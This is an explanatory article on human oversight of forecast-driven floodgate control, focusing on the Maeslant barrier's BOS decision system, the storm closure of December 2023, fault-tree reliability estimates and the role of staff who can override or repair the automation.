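# Human oversight of automatic flood control: barriers, dams and floodgates operated from forecasts

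## Automatic, supervised and advisory control of floodgates

Flood barriers, sluices, pumping stations and dams keep water away from places where people live, or release it before it does harm. At many of these sites, a computer now uses weather and water-level forecasts to calculate how the gates should be set. In an advisory system, the computer only recommends a setting, and a person decides and acts. Under automatic control, the computer moves the gates without waiting for approval. Under supervised automatic control, the computer also moves the gates itself, but staff watch it and can stop it or take over. Human oversight covers what staff can see, decide, stop and repair, which varies considerably between sites.

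### What the gates do, and why they move early

A storm surge is the extra height that wind and low air pressure add to the sea. A storm surge barrier is a row of large movable gates across an estuary or river mouth that keeps the surge out. On ordinary days the gates stand open for ships, tides and fish. The usual reason for building a barrier is that it costs less than raising all the dikes behind it, according to *Overview storm surge barriers* (2018), a report by the Dutch water research institute Deltares for the Danish Coastal Authority.

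Sluices are gates for everyday use. Staff operate the Haringvliet sluices in the south-west Netherlands around the clock, opening them to let river water out to sea and closing them when the sea is high. Pumps remove water from land too low to drain by itself. Dam gates control how much water leaves a reservoir, which can absorb a flood only if it has room.

Most of these gates have to move well before the water arrives. The Thames Barrier in London closes just after low tide, about four hours before the peak of the surge reaches it, according to *The Thames Barrier* by the Environment Agency. The agency, which runs the barrier, can forecast dangerous conditions up to 36 hours ahead. *Storm surge barrier performance* (Mooyaart, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports that moving the gates of the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam into position takes two and a half hours on average, and the port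 needs notice before that. Closing early also keeps the river behind the gates low, which leaves room for water arriving from upstream. The inflatable Ramspol barrier, on a Dutch lake, closes on measured water levels, but all the other large barriers close mainly on forecasts, according to *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025).

### From weather forecast to motor

To decide whether to close the Thames Barrier, the Environment Agency collects readings from satellites, oil rigs, weather ships and coastal stations, and gauges send new figures to the control room every minute. Forecasters combine the astronomical tide, the surge caused by weather over the North Sea, and the flow of the Thames. The tide can be calculated decades ahead from the positions of the sun and moon. The surge can raise or lower the water level, while river water coming downstream raises it from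 the landward side. In the Environment Agency's *Keeping London safe from flooding* (2015), one of the barrier's forecasters recalls the storm of December 2013, when the surge added nearly a metre to the tide and the team's forecast was within one centimetre. Forecasts are not always that accurate, and Mooyaart and colleagues assume a typical error of 20 centimetres for Rotterdam.

At Rotterdam, software carries out every step from this point on. The computer recalculates the expected water levels near Rotterdam and Dordrecht every ten minutes, according to *Intelligent decision and support system*, an account by CGI, the company behind the system. Its decision rules compare the result with the closing level, the forecast or measured water level at which a barrier must close. *Maeslant Barrier*, by Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency that runs the barrier, gives that level as three metres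 above NAP near Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres near Dordrecht. NAP is the Dutch reference height, roughly mean sea level.

*Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, by Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, describes the sequence the computer follows once a forecast passes the closing level. The computer sends a message to the harbour control centre and starts filling the docks where the two gates rest, so that the gates float. Once the water is high enough, the dock doors may open, and the gates then move to the middle of the channel, fill with water and sink to the bottom. If a new forecast no longer shows a dangerous level, the computer can reset the sequence.

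The computer that makes the decision sends each command to a local controller at the barrier and does not drive any motor itself. The controller signals back when work has started and when it has finished. Separate software runs the locomobile, the machine that moves the arms of the gates. In *Formal verification on the Maeslant Barrier Locomobile software*, Visscher worked from a description of that software that was more than 500 pages long.

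People can intervene at any stage between the forecast and the closing of the gates. A forecaster can question a computed water level before anyone acts on it. A controller can decide whether to close the gates, as happens in London. A technician can repair a pump that will not start, and at the Hollandse IJssel barrier, east of Rotterdam, staff can if necessary close the gates by hand from the towers. People have less time to act at the later stages. The forecaster may have a day to think, while the technician has only until the gates must be down.

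### Open when it should be closed, closed when it should be open

A barrier can fail by staying open in a severe storm, which floods the land behind it, or by closing without need, which blocks shipping. About 250 ships pass the Maeslant barrier on an average day. Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans (1999), in *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods*, put the price of a needless closure there at millions of guilders, and add that the Rhine, with no way out to sea, can then flood Rotterdam from the land side.

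Closing the Maeslant barrier whenever there is doubt can be dangerous, because river water standing higher than the sea could push against the gates from the inside and destroy the whole barrier. The software specification was therefore stricter about opening than closing. It allowed a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 that the software would fail to open the barrier on request, and of less than 1 in 10,000 that it would fail to close it when necessary.

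Dam operators face the same dilemma. If they hold water back too long, they may meet the flood with a full lake and have to pass all the floodwater downstream. If they empty part of the lake early and the rain then falls somewhere else, a town loses drinking water or a power station loses water it could have used to generate electricity. A release that is too large or too sudden also floods the people below the dam. In *Model Predictive Control of water resources systems*, Castelletti, Ficchì and colleagues (2023) review 149 journal articles on controllers that plan gate movements from forecasts. They count too little attention to such conflicting aims among the field's main weaknesses.

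How often a barrier makes each error depends on the closing level and on the quality of the forecast. Mooyaart and colleagues put this into a formula:

P(decision to close) = Φ((h − c) / s)

Here h is the highest level the sea reaches in the storm, c is the closing level, s is the standard deviation of the forecast error, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. For the Maeslant barrier they use c = 3.1 metres above mean sea level and s = 0.2 metres. A storm that peaks at 3.1 metres has an even chance of closing the barrier. A storm that peaks at 2.9 metres is too low to require a closure but causes one about 16% of the time. A storm that peaks at 3.3 metres should trigger a closure, but about 16% of the time it does not.

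Lowering the closing level by 20 centimetres would cut those missed decisions at 3.3 metres to about 2%, but the port would then close in half of all storms peaking at 2.9 metres. Only a better forecast reduces both kinds of error at once. A missed decision near the closing level does not necessarily cause flooding, because that level is below the one at which engineers expect the dikes further inland to fail. This margin is there partly to absorb forecast errors.

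Engineers measure a barrier's reliability by its non-closure probability, the chance that it fails to close when closure is demanded. For the Maeslant barrier, Mooyaart and colleagues use 1 in 100. Waasdorp (2025) reports concerns about whether the official analysis behind such estimates is complete. Mooyaart also counts a failure only after a decision to close, so the figure excludes storms where the forecast is too low to prompt that decision. For a storm that peaks at 3.5 metres, the formula gives a chance of about 2.3% that no decision comes. Adding the 1 in 100 chance of a failed closure, the barrier stays open in about 3.3% of such storms. At 3.9 metres the forecast is almost certain to trigger a closure, so nearly all the remaining risk is that the barrier fails to close after the decision.

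### Four arrangements between computer and operator

To tell the arrangements apart, it helps to ask what the gates do when the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the computer does | If nobody responds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| It advises | Forecasts and recommends | The gates stay where they are | Thames Barrier |
| It acts after approval | Prepares the command and waits | The gates stay where they are | A sluice computer that fills in a new gate height and moves the gate once the operator accepts it (hypothetical) |
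| It acts unless stopped | Carries out its own command while people watch | The gates move | Maeslant and Hartel barriers |
| It acts with nobody watching | Carries out its own command | The gates move, and a fault may go unnoticed | A remote weir that adjusts itself at night (hypothetical) |

The Duty Controller makes the final decision on closing the Thames Barrier, guided by information from forecasters and a mathematical matrix of tide, surge and river flow. The barrier has no single closing level. The Maeslant barrier can close without human action, but when Rijkswaterstaat expects flooding, it always has an operational team at the barrier before the closure to watch it and intervene if needed. The nearby Hartel barrier works in the same way, with a team that can overrule the control system.

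Large barriers seldom run unattended. A computer operates the Ramspol barrier automatically, yet Deltares lists five people at the site during normal operation. Some barriers also combine human and automatic control. At the Eastern Scheldt barrier in Zeeland, people decide whether to close the gates, but if they fail to act, an emergency system closes them based on measured water levels.

### When the label misleads

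Names and organisation charts are poor guides to who is in charge of a floodgate. The computer at the Maeslant barrier is officially called the Decision and Support System. The word "support" suggests that it gives advice, but it decides on its own when to close the barrier.

Requiring an operator to approve a computer's recommendations can increase errors. Suppose that one recommendation in a hundred is wrong. An operator who accepts them all unread adds a delay and leaves the error rate unchanged. An operator who reads them, catches half of the wrong ones and rejects one in a hundred of the right ones raises the error rate to about one and a half in a hundred. This operator would reduce errors only by rejecting fewer than about one in 200 of the right recommendations. This calculation treats needless and missed closures as equally bad, although a missed closure would be worse for a city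 below sea level. Human approval is therefore little assurance until someone has counted the errors that the reviewer catches and adds.

The term "fully automatic" can also obscure a barrier's dependence on people. Mooyaart writes that the designers of the Maeslant barrier chose automatic closure to avoid human error. When the barrier later turned out to be less reliable than intended, one of Rijkswaterstaat's two main remedies was to make human repair a formal part of the operation, so that staff could restore failed hardware or software during a closure. The computer still makes the decisions, but the barrier's reliability now depends partly on staff being ready to make repairs.

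*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a study of how to divide control between people and machines, warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for the result. A barrier team that watches an automatic closure on a screen is in much the same position.

### Taking over from the computer

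An override is a person's action that stops, replaces or reverses a command of the automatic system. For example, an operator may halt a closing gate because a ship is still in the opening, or start a closure that the computer did not order. A closure started this way works only if it begins early enough. If the gates take two and a half hours to close, an operator who notices the mistake one hour before the flood peak cannot close them in time.

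To use an override well, a person needs situation awareness, which means understanding what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. This can be hard even for specialists who have the documents in front of them. When Goorden and colleagues modelled the Maeslant rules, they first assumed that the docks could fill only after the harbour had confirmed the computer's message. Experts on the system explained that if no confirmation arrives within a set time, the computer gives a warning and continues. A team member who made the same assumption could see that warning during a storm and conclude that the closure had stopped, while water was already running into the docks.

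People who watch automation instead of operating a system tend to lose situation awareness and practical skill, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* describes how this leaves flight crews less able to fly by hand when the automation fails. A floodgate operator who has watched many smooth test closures could have the same difficulty finishing one manually during a storm at night.

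Staff at different barriers get very different amounts of real practice. The Thames Barrier closed 221 times against floods between 1982 and November 2025, about five times a year, and a person made the decision each time. According to Deltares, the Maeslant barrier is expected to be used once every seven to ten years, apart from an annual test. Its operational team has to be ready to take over from the computer in a real storm, though many members may never have seen the barrier close against one.

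## The Maeslant barrier: a computer decides and a team watches

Dutch engineers call the computer that closes the Maeslant barrier BOS, short for Beslis & Ondersteunend Systeem. BOS also closes the nearby Hartel barrier. It closed the Maeslant barrier against storms in November 2007, January 2018 and December 2023. The 2023 closure is the best documented, because Rijkswaterstaat published the time of almost every step.

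### Why a computer decides

CGI, which built BOS and sells automated alternatives to human control, says the ministry judged it safer to let a computer decide because a person fails about once in every 1,000 decisions. CGI calls this figure scientifically proven but names no study, and it does not present the government's own analysis.

A single error rate for "making a decision" is hard to interpret because people make more mistakes when they are short of time or the rule is unclear, and fewer when a colleague checks their work. The figure also could not have come from experience with storm surge barriers. If the Maeslant barrier closes once every seven to ten years, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean one wrong decision about every 7,000 to 10,000 years. Even the 221 closures of the Thames Barrier are too few to distinguish that rate from one twice as high.

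If a person does err once in 1,000 times, whether that justifies automatic control depends on how reliable the decision has to be. CGI writes that BOS may wrongly leave the barrier open no more than once in 100,000 times, while Chaudron and colleagues give a looser limit of 1 in 10,000 for failing to close. A person with that error rate would meet neither requirement. However, Dutch law allows the barrier as a whole to fail in 1 of every 100 necessary closures, and the person's errors would account for only a tenth of those allowed failures.

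Forecast errors can matter much more than human errors. In a storm that peaks at 3.5 metres, the formula of Mooyaart and colleagues gives a 2.3% chance that the forecast is too low to prompt a closure. That is 23 times the human error rate CGI quotes, and a computer that relies on the same forecast would also leave the barrier open.

A better argument for automatic control may be that the Maeslant barrier rarely closes, so a duty controller there would get far less practice than those in London. But the people who watch BOS get just as little practice deciding when to overrule it.

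### The decision rule

BOS bases its forecasts on data that include wind speed and direction, according to *Definitief BIT-advies project BEST2DO* (2023) by Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, the Dutch government's ICT advisers. It decides to close the barrier if it forecasts a water level above 3.00 metres NAP at Rotterdam or 2.90 metres at Dordrecht. BOS calls in the operational team at a lower level, which was 2.60 metres at Rotterdam according to *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007), a report in the Dutch water magazine H2O. The team may therefore assemble for a storm during which the barrier stays open.

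The two closing levels determine whether the barrier closes, and the flow of the Rhine determines when. Waasdorp (2025), in *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, describes two procedures, which depend on the flow at Lobith, near the German border:

- Below 6,000 cubic metres per second, the barrier can stay open until the sea rises above 2 metres NAP.
- Above 6,000 cubic metres per second, the barrier closes around low water, at the moment when the tidal current turns.

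The earlier closure leaves more room behind the barrier for river water. When the river flows at 6,000 cubic metres per second, 21.6 million cubic metres pass Lobith every hour, and part of that water ends up behind the barrier. But closing early also blocks the port for longer and gives the team less time to object.

At the Maeslant barrier, BOS sends commands to a local controller called BESW, which directs the locomobile software. Staff can also operate both barriers locally if they need to.

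### The closure of 21 December 2023

*Stormvloedrapport SR101* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs storm Pia's surge. Forecasters saw it coming more than a week ahead, but their scenarios differed too much to predict the water level early. The tide was close to neap, the weakest of the fortnight, and would have reached only 1.15 metres at Hoek van Holland, next to the barrier, but the storm added 1.98 metres.

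Don de Bake, who led the closure, wrote the report's account of the Maeslant barrier. The table combines the times he gives with the measured peak of the surge.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 December, about 01:00 | BOS pages the operational team |
| About 03:00 | The team is complete on both banks and at the Hartel barrier; the expected closing time is 20:10 |
| 12:10 | The port receives an advance warning |
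| 16:30 | The port receives the request to stop shipping |
| 18:30 | The shipping signals at the barrier turn red |
| 20:10 | The gates move out into the channel |
| About 20:40 | The gates start to sink |
| About 21:30 | Both gates rest on the riverbed |
| 22:20 | The sea peaks at 3.13 metres NAP at Hoek van Holland |
| 22 December, about 02:00 | The river behind the gates stands higher than the sea |
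| About 04:00 | The gates are afloat again |
| About 04:30 | The gates are back in their docks |
| Shortly before 05:00 | Shipping resumes |
| Shortly before 06:00 | The team disbands |

BOS controlled the whole closure. The forecasts changed so little during the day that the gates moved out at exactly the time that had been predicted 17 hours earlier.

The forecasters at Rijkswaterstaat's water management centre in Lelystad had agreed with the barrier managers to calculate every water level as if the barrier stayed open. At 10:00, they expected 3.00 metres at Rotterdam, and the water reached only 2.44 metres. They expected 2.40 metres at Dordrecht, and the gauge showed 1.97. Closing the barrier probably caused most of the difference at Rotterdam. Zijderveld and colleagues suggest that Rijkswaterstaat may need to change the convention of assuming an open barrier, because the public can misunderstand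 it.

Hoek van Holland is a fairer test of the forecast because it lies on the sea side of the gates. The forecast there was 3.10 metres, three centimetres below the measured peak. The forecast was less accurate for Delfzijl, at the other end of the Dutch coast, where the water peaked 58 centimetres below the predicted level. That error was still within the 65 centimetres that Rijkswaterstaat's standard allows.

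Nobody can measure how high the water at Rotterdam would have risen with the barrier open. The forecasters predicted a peak exactly at the closing level, and BOS, which makes its own calculation, put it higher. With a typical forecast error of 20 centimetres, the peak could easily have been 2.90 metres, and the rule would not have required closure. Engineers can rerun their models with the weather that actually occurred, but this gives only a better estimate.

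### Whether the computer acted before people could

Rijkswaterstaat had assigned the decision to close the barrier to the computer, BOS, before the December closure. De Bake's timetable does not support some popular accounts that BOS pre-empted a human decision. The team was in place 17 hours before the gates moved, the port had eight hours' warning, and forecasters had told the barrier managers that a closure was likely.

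BOS did act before people in one respect, by paging the team about nine hours before the forecasters issued their figure for Rotterdam. This gave the team more time to check the computer's plan.

Water News Europe's *World's largest storm surge barrier closes for first time during storm* contains a different mistake. The barrier had already closed in storms in 2007 and 2018, and the December closure was the first automatic one at the normal closing level.

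### What the team has to know, and by when

De Bake describes the team's task as supervising the closure and intervening if BOS breaks down or seems about to make a wrong decision. Neither happened on the night of the 2007 closure, when nearly 20 people were at the barrier in three groups: one for hydraulics, one of technical specialists and one to make decisions. The specialists followed each step on monitors and a central control panel and could switch to manual control. Rijkswaterstaat counts on such interventions when it calculates the barrier's reliability.

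Rijkswaterstaat adviser Harold van Waveren says in *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (2026), a report on overdue maintenance by the Dutch television programme EenVandaag, that staff can simply ignore the software, pull the plug "so to speak", and close the barrier by hand. This is a convincing safeguard if the computer has visibly stopped working, but it is less useful if BOS makes a wrong decision, because the system may still appear to be running normally.

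To recognise a wrong decision, the team needs a second forecast for Rotterdam and Dordrecht that also assumes an open barrier. The figures from Lelystad can serve as this forecast, but they will not reveal an error in weather data that the computer's forecast also uses. The gauge at Rotterdam cannot replace a forecast, because by the time it shows three metres it is too late to close the barrier. The team also needs the flow at Lobith, which determines the right moment to close, and must know how old the computer's data are and which command comes next.

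A small difference between two forecasts is a poor reason to intervene. If BOS forecast 3.05 metres and Lelystad forecast 2.95, the difference would be well within the normal forecast error, and an override would only replace one uncertain figure with another. The team would have better grounds if a gauge had stuck, if the weather data were many hours old, or if BOS was not set to close the barrier while Lelystad forecast 3.50 metres.

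The December timetable shows how early the team would have had to act if BOS had wrongly planned no closure. To move the gates out at 20:10, staff would have had to ask the port to stop shipping at about 16:30, nearly six hours before the sea peaked, and fill the docks before the gates could leave. The forecast from Lelystad came at 10:00, so the team would have had six and a half hours to notice the disagreement, find its cause and decide. They could have started later only by clearing the ships faster or accepting more water behind the gates.

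If BOS had instead planned a needless closure, an objection before 16:30 would have spared the port any disruption. After 18:30 ships were waiting, and the later BOS was stopped, the less time the port would have saved. A mistaken override would still have left Rotterdam exposed to the surge.

The gates must also be reopened in time, because they can withstand only limited pressure from the river side. That pressure began to build at about 02:00, and the gates were afloat about two hours later. If BOS had failed during those two hours, staff would have had to refloat the gates manually, at least 23 hours after the team assembled. De Bake mentions no change of shift and writes that the team disbanded "tired but satisfied". If the same people stayed throughout, they were on duty for about 27 hours.

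Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026) notes that Dutch law sets no limit on the chance that a barrier fails to open, and recommends measurable requirements for barriers where such a failure matters.

### Earlier storms and the choice of closing level

The sea reached 3.16 metres NAP outside the barrier in November 2007, slightly higher than in 2023. A guide at the barrier's visitor centre told H2O that low-lying quays in Rotterdam would have flooded if the gates had stayed open. Yet Zijderveld and colleagues call the 2023 closure the first automatic one at the normal closing level, which applies at Rotterdam, not at sea. A computer also carried out the 2007 closure, so that closure presumably used a lower threshold.

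For the next closure, during storm Eleanor on 3 January 2018, Rijkswaterstaat lowered the closing level to 2.60 metres beforehand to test the barrier in stormy conditions, according to Dutch Water Sector. DutchNews.nl's *The Netherlands closes all five storm surge barriers* (2018) reports that crowds and government officials came to watch. BOS closed the gates, but only because people had changed its rule before the storm. Lowering the closing level gives people more control than anything the team can do during a closure, and it doesn't require anyone to judge a forecast under pressure.

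The closing level also determines which places flood while the barrier stays open. After the storms of October 2026, Hart van Nederland's *40 centimeter water boven kade in Vlaardingen* (2026) reported that the water at a harbour quay in Vlaardingen, a town on the river behind the barrier, had reached 2.37 metres NAP, about 40 centimetres above the quay. A local brewer said that trouble starts at 2.20 metres and that he had again got out his sandbags, flood boards and pumps. A lower closing level could keep such quays dry, but the port would close much more often.

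Other barriers close at lower levels. The closing level of the Hollandse IJssel barrier is 2.00 metres. Watermanagementcentrum Nederland reported that the barrier closed twice during storm Benjamin in October 2025.

### Test closures

Storms rarely close the Maeslant barrier, so staff get most of their practice from tests. They test the barrier every month and close it completely once a year. Keringhuis, the visitor centre, gave 12 September as the date of the 2026 test closure. *Maeslantkering sluit zaterdag en legt scheepvaart tijdelijk stil*, a report by the local news outlet WOS, announced that shipping would stop from 12:50 that Saturday until 04:25 on Sunday, more than 15 hours, compared with about ten and a half during the storm closure of December 2023.

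A test closure shows whether the gates move and lets the team practise with the port. Everyone knows the date in advance, so the test gives staff little practice in deciding whether BOS is wrong about a storm. A simulator could provide that practice. In 2023, Adviescollege ICT-toetsing recommended that Rijkswaterstaat turn its software test environment into a full simulator that can reproduce rare fault messages. The advisers wanted this for checking software, but it could also present the team with stale data or a missing closure command.

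### Ageing control software

Rijkswaterstaat gives the same closing levels on its website as in the 2023 storm report. The main change under way is to the Maeslant barrier's control software, which Van Waveren told EenVandaag in October 2026 is due for replacement. He said software is the greatest risk to a timely closure. He also said that two of the country's six storm surge barriers, which he did not name, had failed to meet their legal requirements in 2025. Rijkswaterstaat has responded with technical improvements, extra staffing measures and closer monitoring.

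In 2023 the ICT advisers had judged some of this software more favourably. They examined the control systems of the Hartel barrier and the locomobile, and could trace none of about 2,100 incidents over twelve years to software errors. They recommended keeping those programs and replacing only the hardware. Their finding does not cover BOS or BESW, and they could obtain only a small part of the log files.

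Rijkswaterstaat plans to replace BESW, the system that carries out the commands from BOS. *BESW 2030* (Rijkswaterstaat, 2025) schedules the development for 2025 to 2030. In September 2026, the minister sent parliament the ICT advisers' review of the project with a letter, *Resultaten Onderzoek Adviescollege ICT-toetsing naar vervanging BESW (Bediening- en Besturingssysteem Waterweg)* (1848.nl, 2026).

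The replacement will also affect the people who have to take over when the software fails. Two of the technical specialists H2O interviewed in 2007 had worked on the barrier since its construction and learned the job there. Their successors will have to learn a new BESW from tests and simulations, and may wait years to see it work in a storm.

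## How the Maeslant barrier's reliability is calculated and its software checked

The Maeslant barrier has closed against three storms, far too few to show how often it would fail. A barrier that failed one time in five would still have about an even chance of closing in all three. Rijkswaterstaat would need about 300 consecutive successful closures to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the barrier fails no more than once in 100 closures. Instead, it calculates the non-closure probability from the failure rates of the barrier's parts, then subtracts the failures it expects the operational team to fix in time.

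### The legal limit

The Dutch Water Act allows the Maeslant barrier to fail at most 1 in every 100 times it needs to close. The limit for the Hartel barrier is 1 in 10, according to Adviescollege ICT-toetsing.

The requirement was once ten times stricter. An older safety assessment on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's website for official documents, gives a minimum reliability of 99.9%, or no more than one failure in 1,000 closures. This may help to explain why the ministry preferred a computer. CGI quotes a human error rate of one wrong decision in 1,000, which would have reached the limit even if the pumps and gates never failed.

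The limit applies to each closure, so how often the barrier fails also depends on how often it has to close. With one closure every seven to ten years, a barrier exactly at the limit would fail once every 700 to 1,000 years. If sea-level rise doubled the number of closures, the barrier would fail twice as often and still meet the limit. The dikes further inland may still hold after a failed closure, so a formal verdict under the older assessment required examining the barrier and those dikes as one system.

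A barrier can stop meeting its requirements without visibly failing. In its latest report on the state of Dutch infrastructure, Rijkswaterstaat rated its storm surge barriers "matig" (mediocre) for the first time, according to EenVandaag.

### Fault trees and cut sets

To build a fault tree, engineers start with the event they want to avoid, here the barrier failing to close, and ask which failures could cause it. They then ask what could cause each of those failures, and continue until they reach parts whose failure rates they can look up or estimate. Each branch point shows whether one failure is enough to cause the event above it or whether several must occur together.

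In an invented example, a closure needs a working controller and at least one of two pumps. The controller fails once in 500 closures and each pump once in 20. The two minimal cut sets are the controller alone and the two pumps together.

P(failure) ≈ 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0045

This is within the limit of 0.01. Now suppose that both pumps run on the same power supply, which fails once in 100 closures. The supply is a cut set by itself, so the total rises to 0.0145. An engineer who left it out of the tree would report less than a third of the real risk. Waasdorp writes that the Maeslant tree includes such shared causes, but that links between failures created by ageing or postponed maintenance are hard to quantify and may be underrepresented.

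The real tree is far larger than this example. For his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Waasdorp traced its main failure paths and repeatedly found the same motherboard 20 to 22 layers down. Some parts had a failure probability of exactly 0, meaning they would never fail, and others had a probability of 1, meaning they would always fail. The documentation was not clear enough for him to tell whether these values were deliberate.

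One person maintains the tree. An internal Rijkswaterstaat review in 2021 called the analysis "full of mistakes". In its 2022 statutory assessment, Rijkswaterstaat concluded that nobody could verify the analysis independently because its assumptions, data and methods were not transparent enough.

### Counting on the team

Rijkswaterstaat accounts for the operational team only after the software has worked out the cut sets. A separate model, OPSCHEP, lists the actions staff can take when equipment fails and the probability that each goes wrong. Engineers use these actions to reduce the probability of a cut set, or leave it unchanged if no action is suitable. The error probabilities come from THERP, a method for predicting human error that Swain and Guttmann published in 1983 and that engineers use for nuclear power plants.

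In another invented example, the automatic closure fails with a probability of 0.05, and the team fails to recover from one fault in ten:

0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

The barrier then stays open once in 200 closures, half of what the law allows. But the storm that causes the fault may also hamper the team, for example by cutting the power to the lights or flooding a path. If recovery then fails half the time, the result is:

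0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

This is two and a half times the limit, although the equipment is no less reliable than before. Even if only a quarter of the faults arise in this way, and the team deals with the rest as well as usual, the barrier is exactly at the limit.

The official analysis assumes that the chance of non-closure does not depend on the storm because, Waasdorp explains, Rijkswaterstaat has too little experience of closures in severe storms to do otherwise. Conditions on the site give some reason to doubt it. Trace-Kleeberg, Saman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing the role of a probabilistic model for guiding storm surge barrier maintenance* that maintenance staff have to stop work when the water at the barrier reaches 1.70 metres NAP. Above that level, waves and ships' wakes reach the low ground beside the gates and make them hard to get to, and water can spill over the dock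 doors. When the Rhine is not high, the barrier can stay open until the sea passes 2 metres, so a technician might have to reach a fault when the water is already too high for ordinary maintenance.

The thesis does not make clear how much the barrier depends on such repairs, because Waasdorp gives two different results for the same tree. In one passage, the probability of non-closure is 0.7, falling to 0.56 if the software that steers the dock doors is moved up one reliability class. In a later passage, it is 0.07, rising to 0.12 when he adds an event with a probability of 0.05. Since 0.07 plus 0.05 is 0.12, the earlier figures are probably misprints for 0.07 and 0.056.

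All these figures leave out human recovery, so they do not show that the barrier breaks the law, but they do show how much compliance depends on staff. If the automatic system fails in 7 of every 100 closures, staff have to recover at least six of those seven for the barrier to meet the limit. If the failure probability were 0.7 after all, they would have to recover at least 69 of every 70 failed closures.

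A fault in BESW, the barrier's software control system, could both stop the automatic closure and obstruct staff trying to close the barrier themselves. Rijkswaterstaat's *BESW 2030* describes how staff follow the barrier on computer screens and intervene through a panel of buttons, both of which are part of BESW. Staff can also control individual devices from the cabinets that power the motors, but only if BESW permits it, according to *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025).

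Staff closed the barrier manually, without the automatic sequence, in a planned test in 2016, according to Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds voor het jaar 2019* (2019). As in other test closures, they knew in advance what they would have to do.

### What the estimate may leave out

Waasdorp looked for events missing from the official analysis and concluded that they could raise the probability of non-closure about tenfold or lower it by up to half. He listed 58 candidates using four standard techniques. With one he asked how each component could fail, and with another he looked for outside threats, such as lightning or an out-of-control ship. Teams of specialists normally do this work, but Waasdorp did most of it alone, with informal advice, and presents the list as a starting point.

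He then dropped events that seemed much less likely than 1 in 100 per closure, and those he could not quantify. Problems with BESW seemed likely enough to include, but he had to leave them out because an expert from Rijkswaterstaat could not disclose how often they occur. He also dropped errors in weather data and predictions, whose probability he estimated at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. This estimate seems too low for storms that peak just above the closing level, because the formula of Mooyaart and colleagues gives a higher chance of a missed decision for those storms.

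Three kinds of omission remained:

- events that are missing from the analysis because nobody knows about them or because engineers underestimate them
- ageing, which makes parts fail more often than the constant rates in the tree imply
- human recovery whose success rate nobody has verified

#### Missing events

Four of the nine experts Waasdorp approached took part. They named events they thought the analysis had missed, such as severe storm conditions or lost knowledge, and estimated by what percentage each would raise a 0.01 probability that the barrier would not close. Their middle estimates averaged 5%, which would raise the probability to 0.0105. They disagreed widely. One thought storm conditions could as much as double the probability, while another expected people to make the barrier more reliable and so gave negative figures for human decisions.

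When Waasdorp combined all the events, the non-closure probability came out between 0.307 and 0.335, more than 30 times the legal limit. He warns against taking this literally, and his formula gives a strong reason not to:

P(failure) = 1 − [1 − 0.01 × (1 + δ₁)] × [1 − 0.01 × (1 + δ₂)] × …

Here δ₁ is the increase the experts expect from the first event, δ₂ the increase from the second, and so on. The formula counts the original 1 in 100 again for every event on the list. His results match a list of 36 events. If the experts had expected no increase from any of them, the formula would still have given 0.30, so almost all of the rise comes from this repeated counting.

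Counting the original risk once and adding 36 increases of 5% gives about 0.028. That is still nearly three times the limit, but it is based on four people's guesses about events that partly overlap.

Consultants at Horvat & Partners had earlier argued that engineers need not model missing events separately, because cautious estimates elsewhere in the tree already cover them. Waasdorp disagrees. He argues that nobody can tell whether those estimates are cautious enough, and that they cannot cover a type of failure that is missing from the tree. He is right about the principle, but this does not show that the official figure is too low, since some of the cautious estimates may be far too high.

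#### Ageing

Parts tend to fail more often when they are new and when they wear out, with a steadier period in between. The tree mostly assumes that parts are in the steadier period. For parts that experts consider worn out, Rijkswaterstaat already recalculates the failure rate every year. Waasdorp could not quantify the remaining error because nobody has collected enough data on how the barrier's parts age. He points out that better records might also show that parts last longer than expected.

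The assumption of a steady failure rate depends on maintenance being done on time. Staff work on the barrier only from 15 April to 30 September, and inspections and the annual test closure take up about a month of that. Since late 2021, an advisory system has used 50 weather forecasts to estimate the risk that high water will interrupt the work. Trace-Kleeberg and colleagues ran it on 16 years of past forecasts and found that 33.1% of its outcomes were false alarms. Staff who follow all its warnings will be safer, but they will lose days on which they could have replaced ageing parts.

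#### Unverified recovery

According to Waasdorp's thesis, Rijkswaterstaat has not checked the error probabilities in the database of actions behind OPSCHEP against the performance of the barrier's staff. Several experts told Waasdorp that these probabilities also take too little account of stress, time pressure and the complexity of the task.

To see how much this might matter, he compared three levels of training. He took error probabilities from THERP and multiplied them by the probability of a machine failure. The error probabilities range from 0.001 for a highly trained operator noticing a simple signal to 0.6 for an untrained one diagnosing a complex fault. He then drew 10,000 random samples for each level and scaled the results so that ordinary training gave a 0.01 probability of the barrier failing to close.

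| Level of training | Median non-closure probability |
|---|---|
| High | 0.004 |
| Ordinary | 0.01 |
| Low | 0.09 |

These figures show how sensitive the estimate is, but they probably exaggerate the effect. Waasdorp scales the whole 0.01 as if a person could have prevented every failure, but better training cannot prevent a failure for which no repair exists. His low level also represents untrained people, who are unlikely to be on the team. Still, if staff have to correct six of every seven failures of the automatic system, Rijkswaterstaat needs to know how often they succeed to show that the barrier meets the limit.

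Waasdorp recommends measuring how people perform in realistic exercises, as the Dutch armed forces and the nuclear industry do. He also wants staff to test equipment after maintenance. An expert told him about a water pump that nobody had tested after servicing, so staff discovered its fault only when they needed the pump.

### How often does software fail?

Mechanical parts wear out, and engineers can count how often similar parts have failed elsewhere. Software instead fails when a situation arises that its programmers handled wrongly, and for a unique barrier there is no comparable software whose failures engineers could count.

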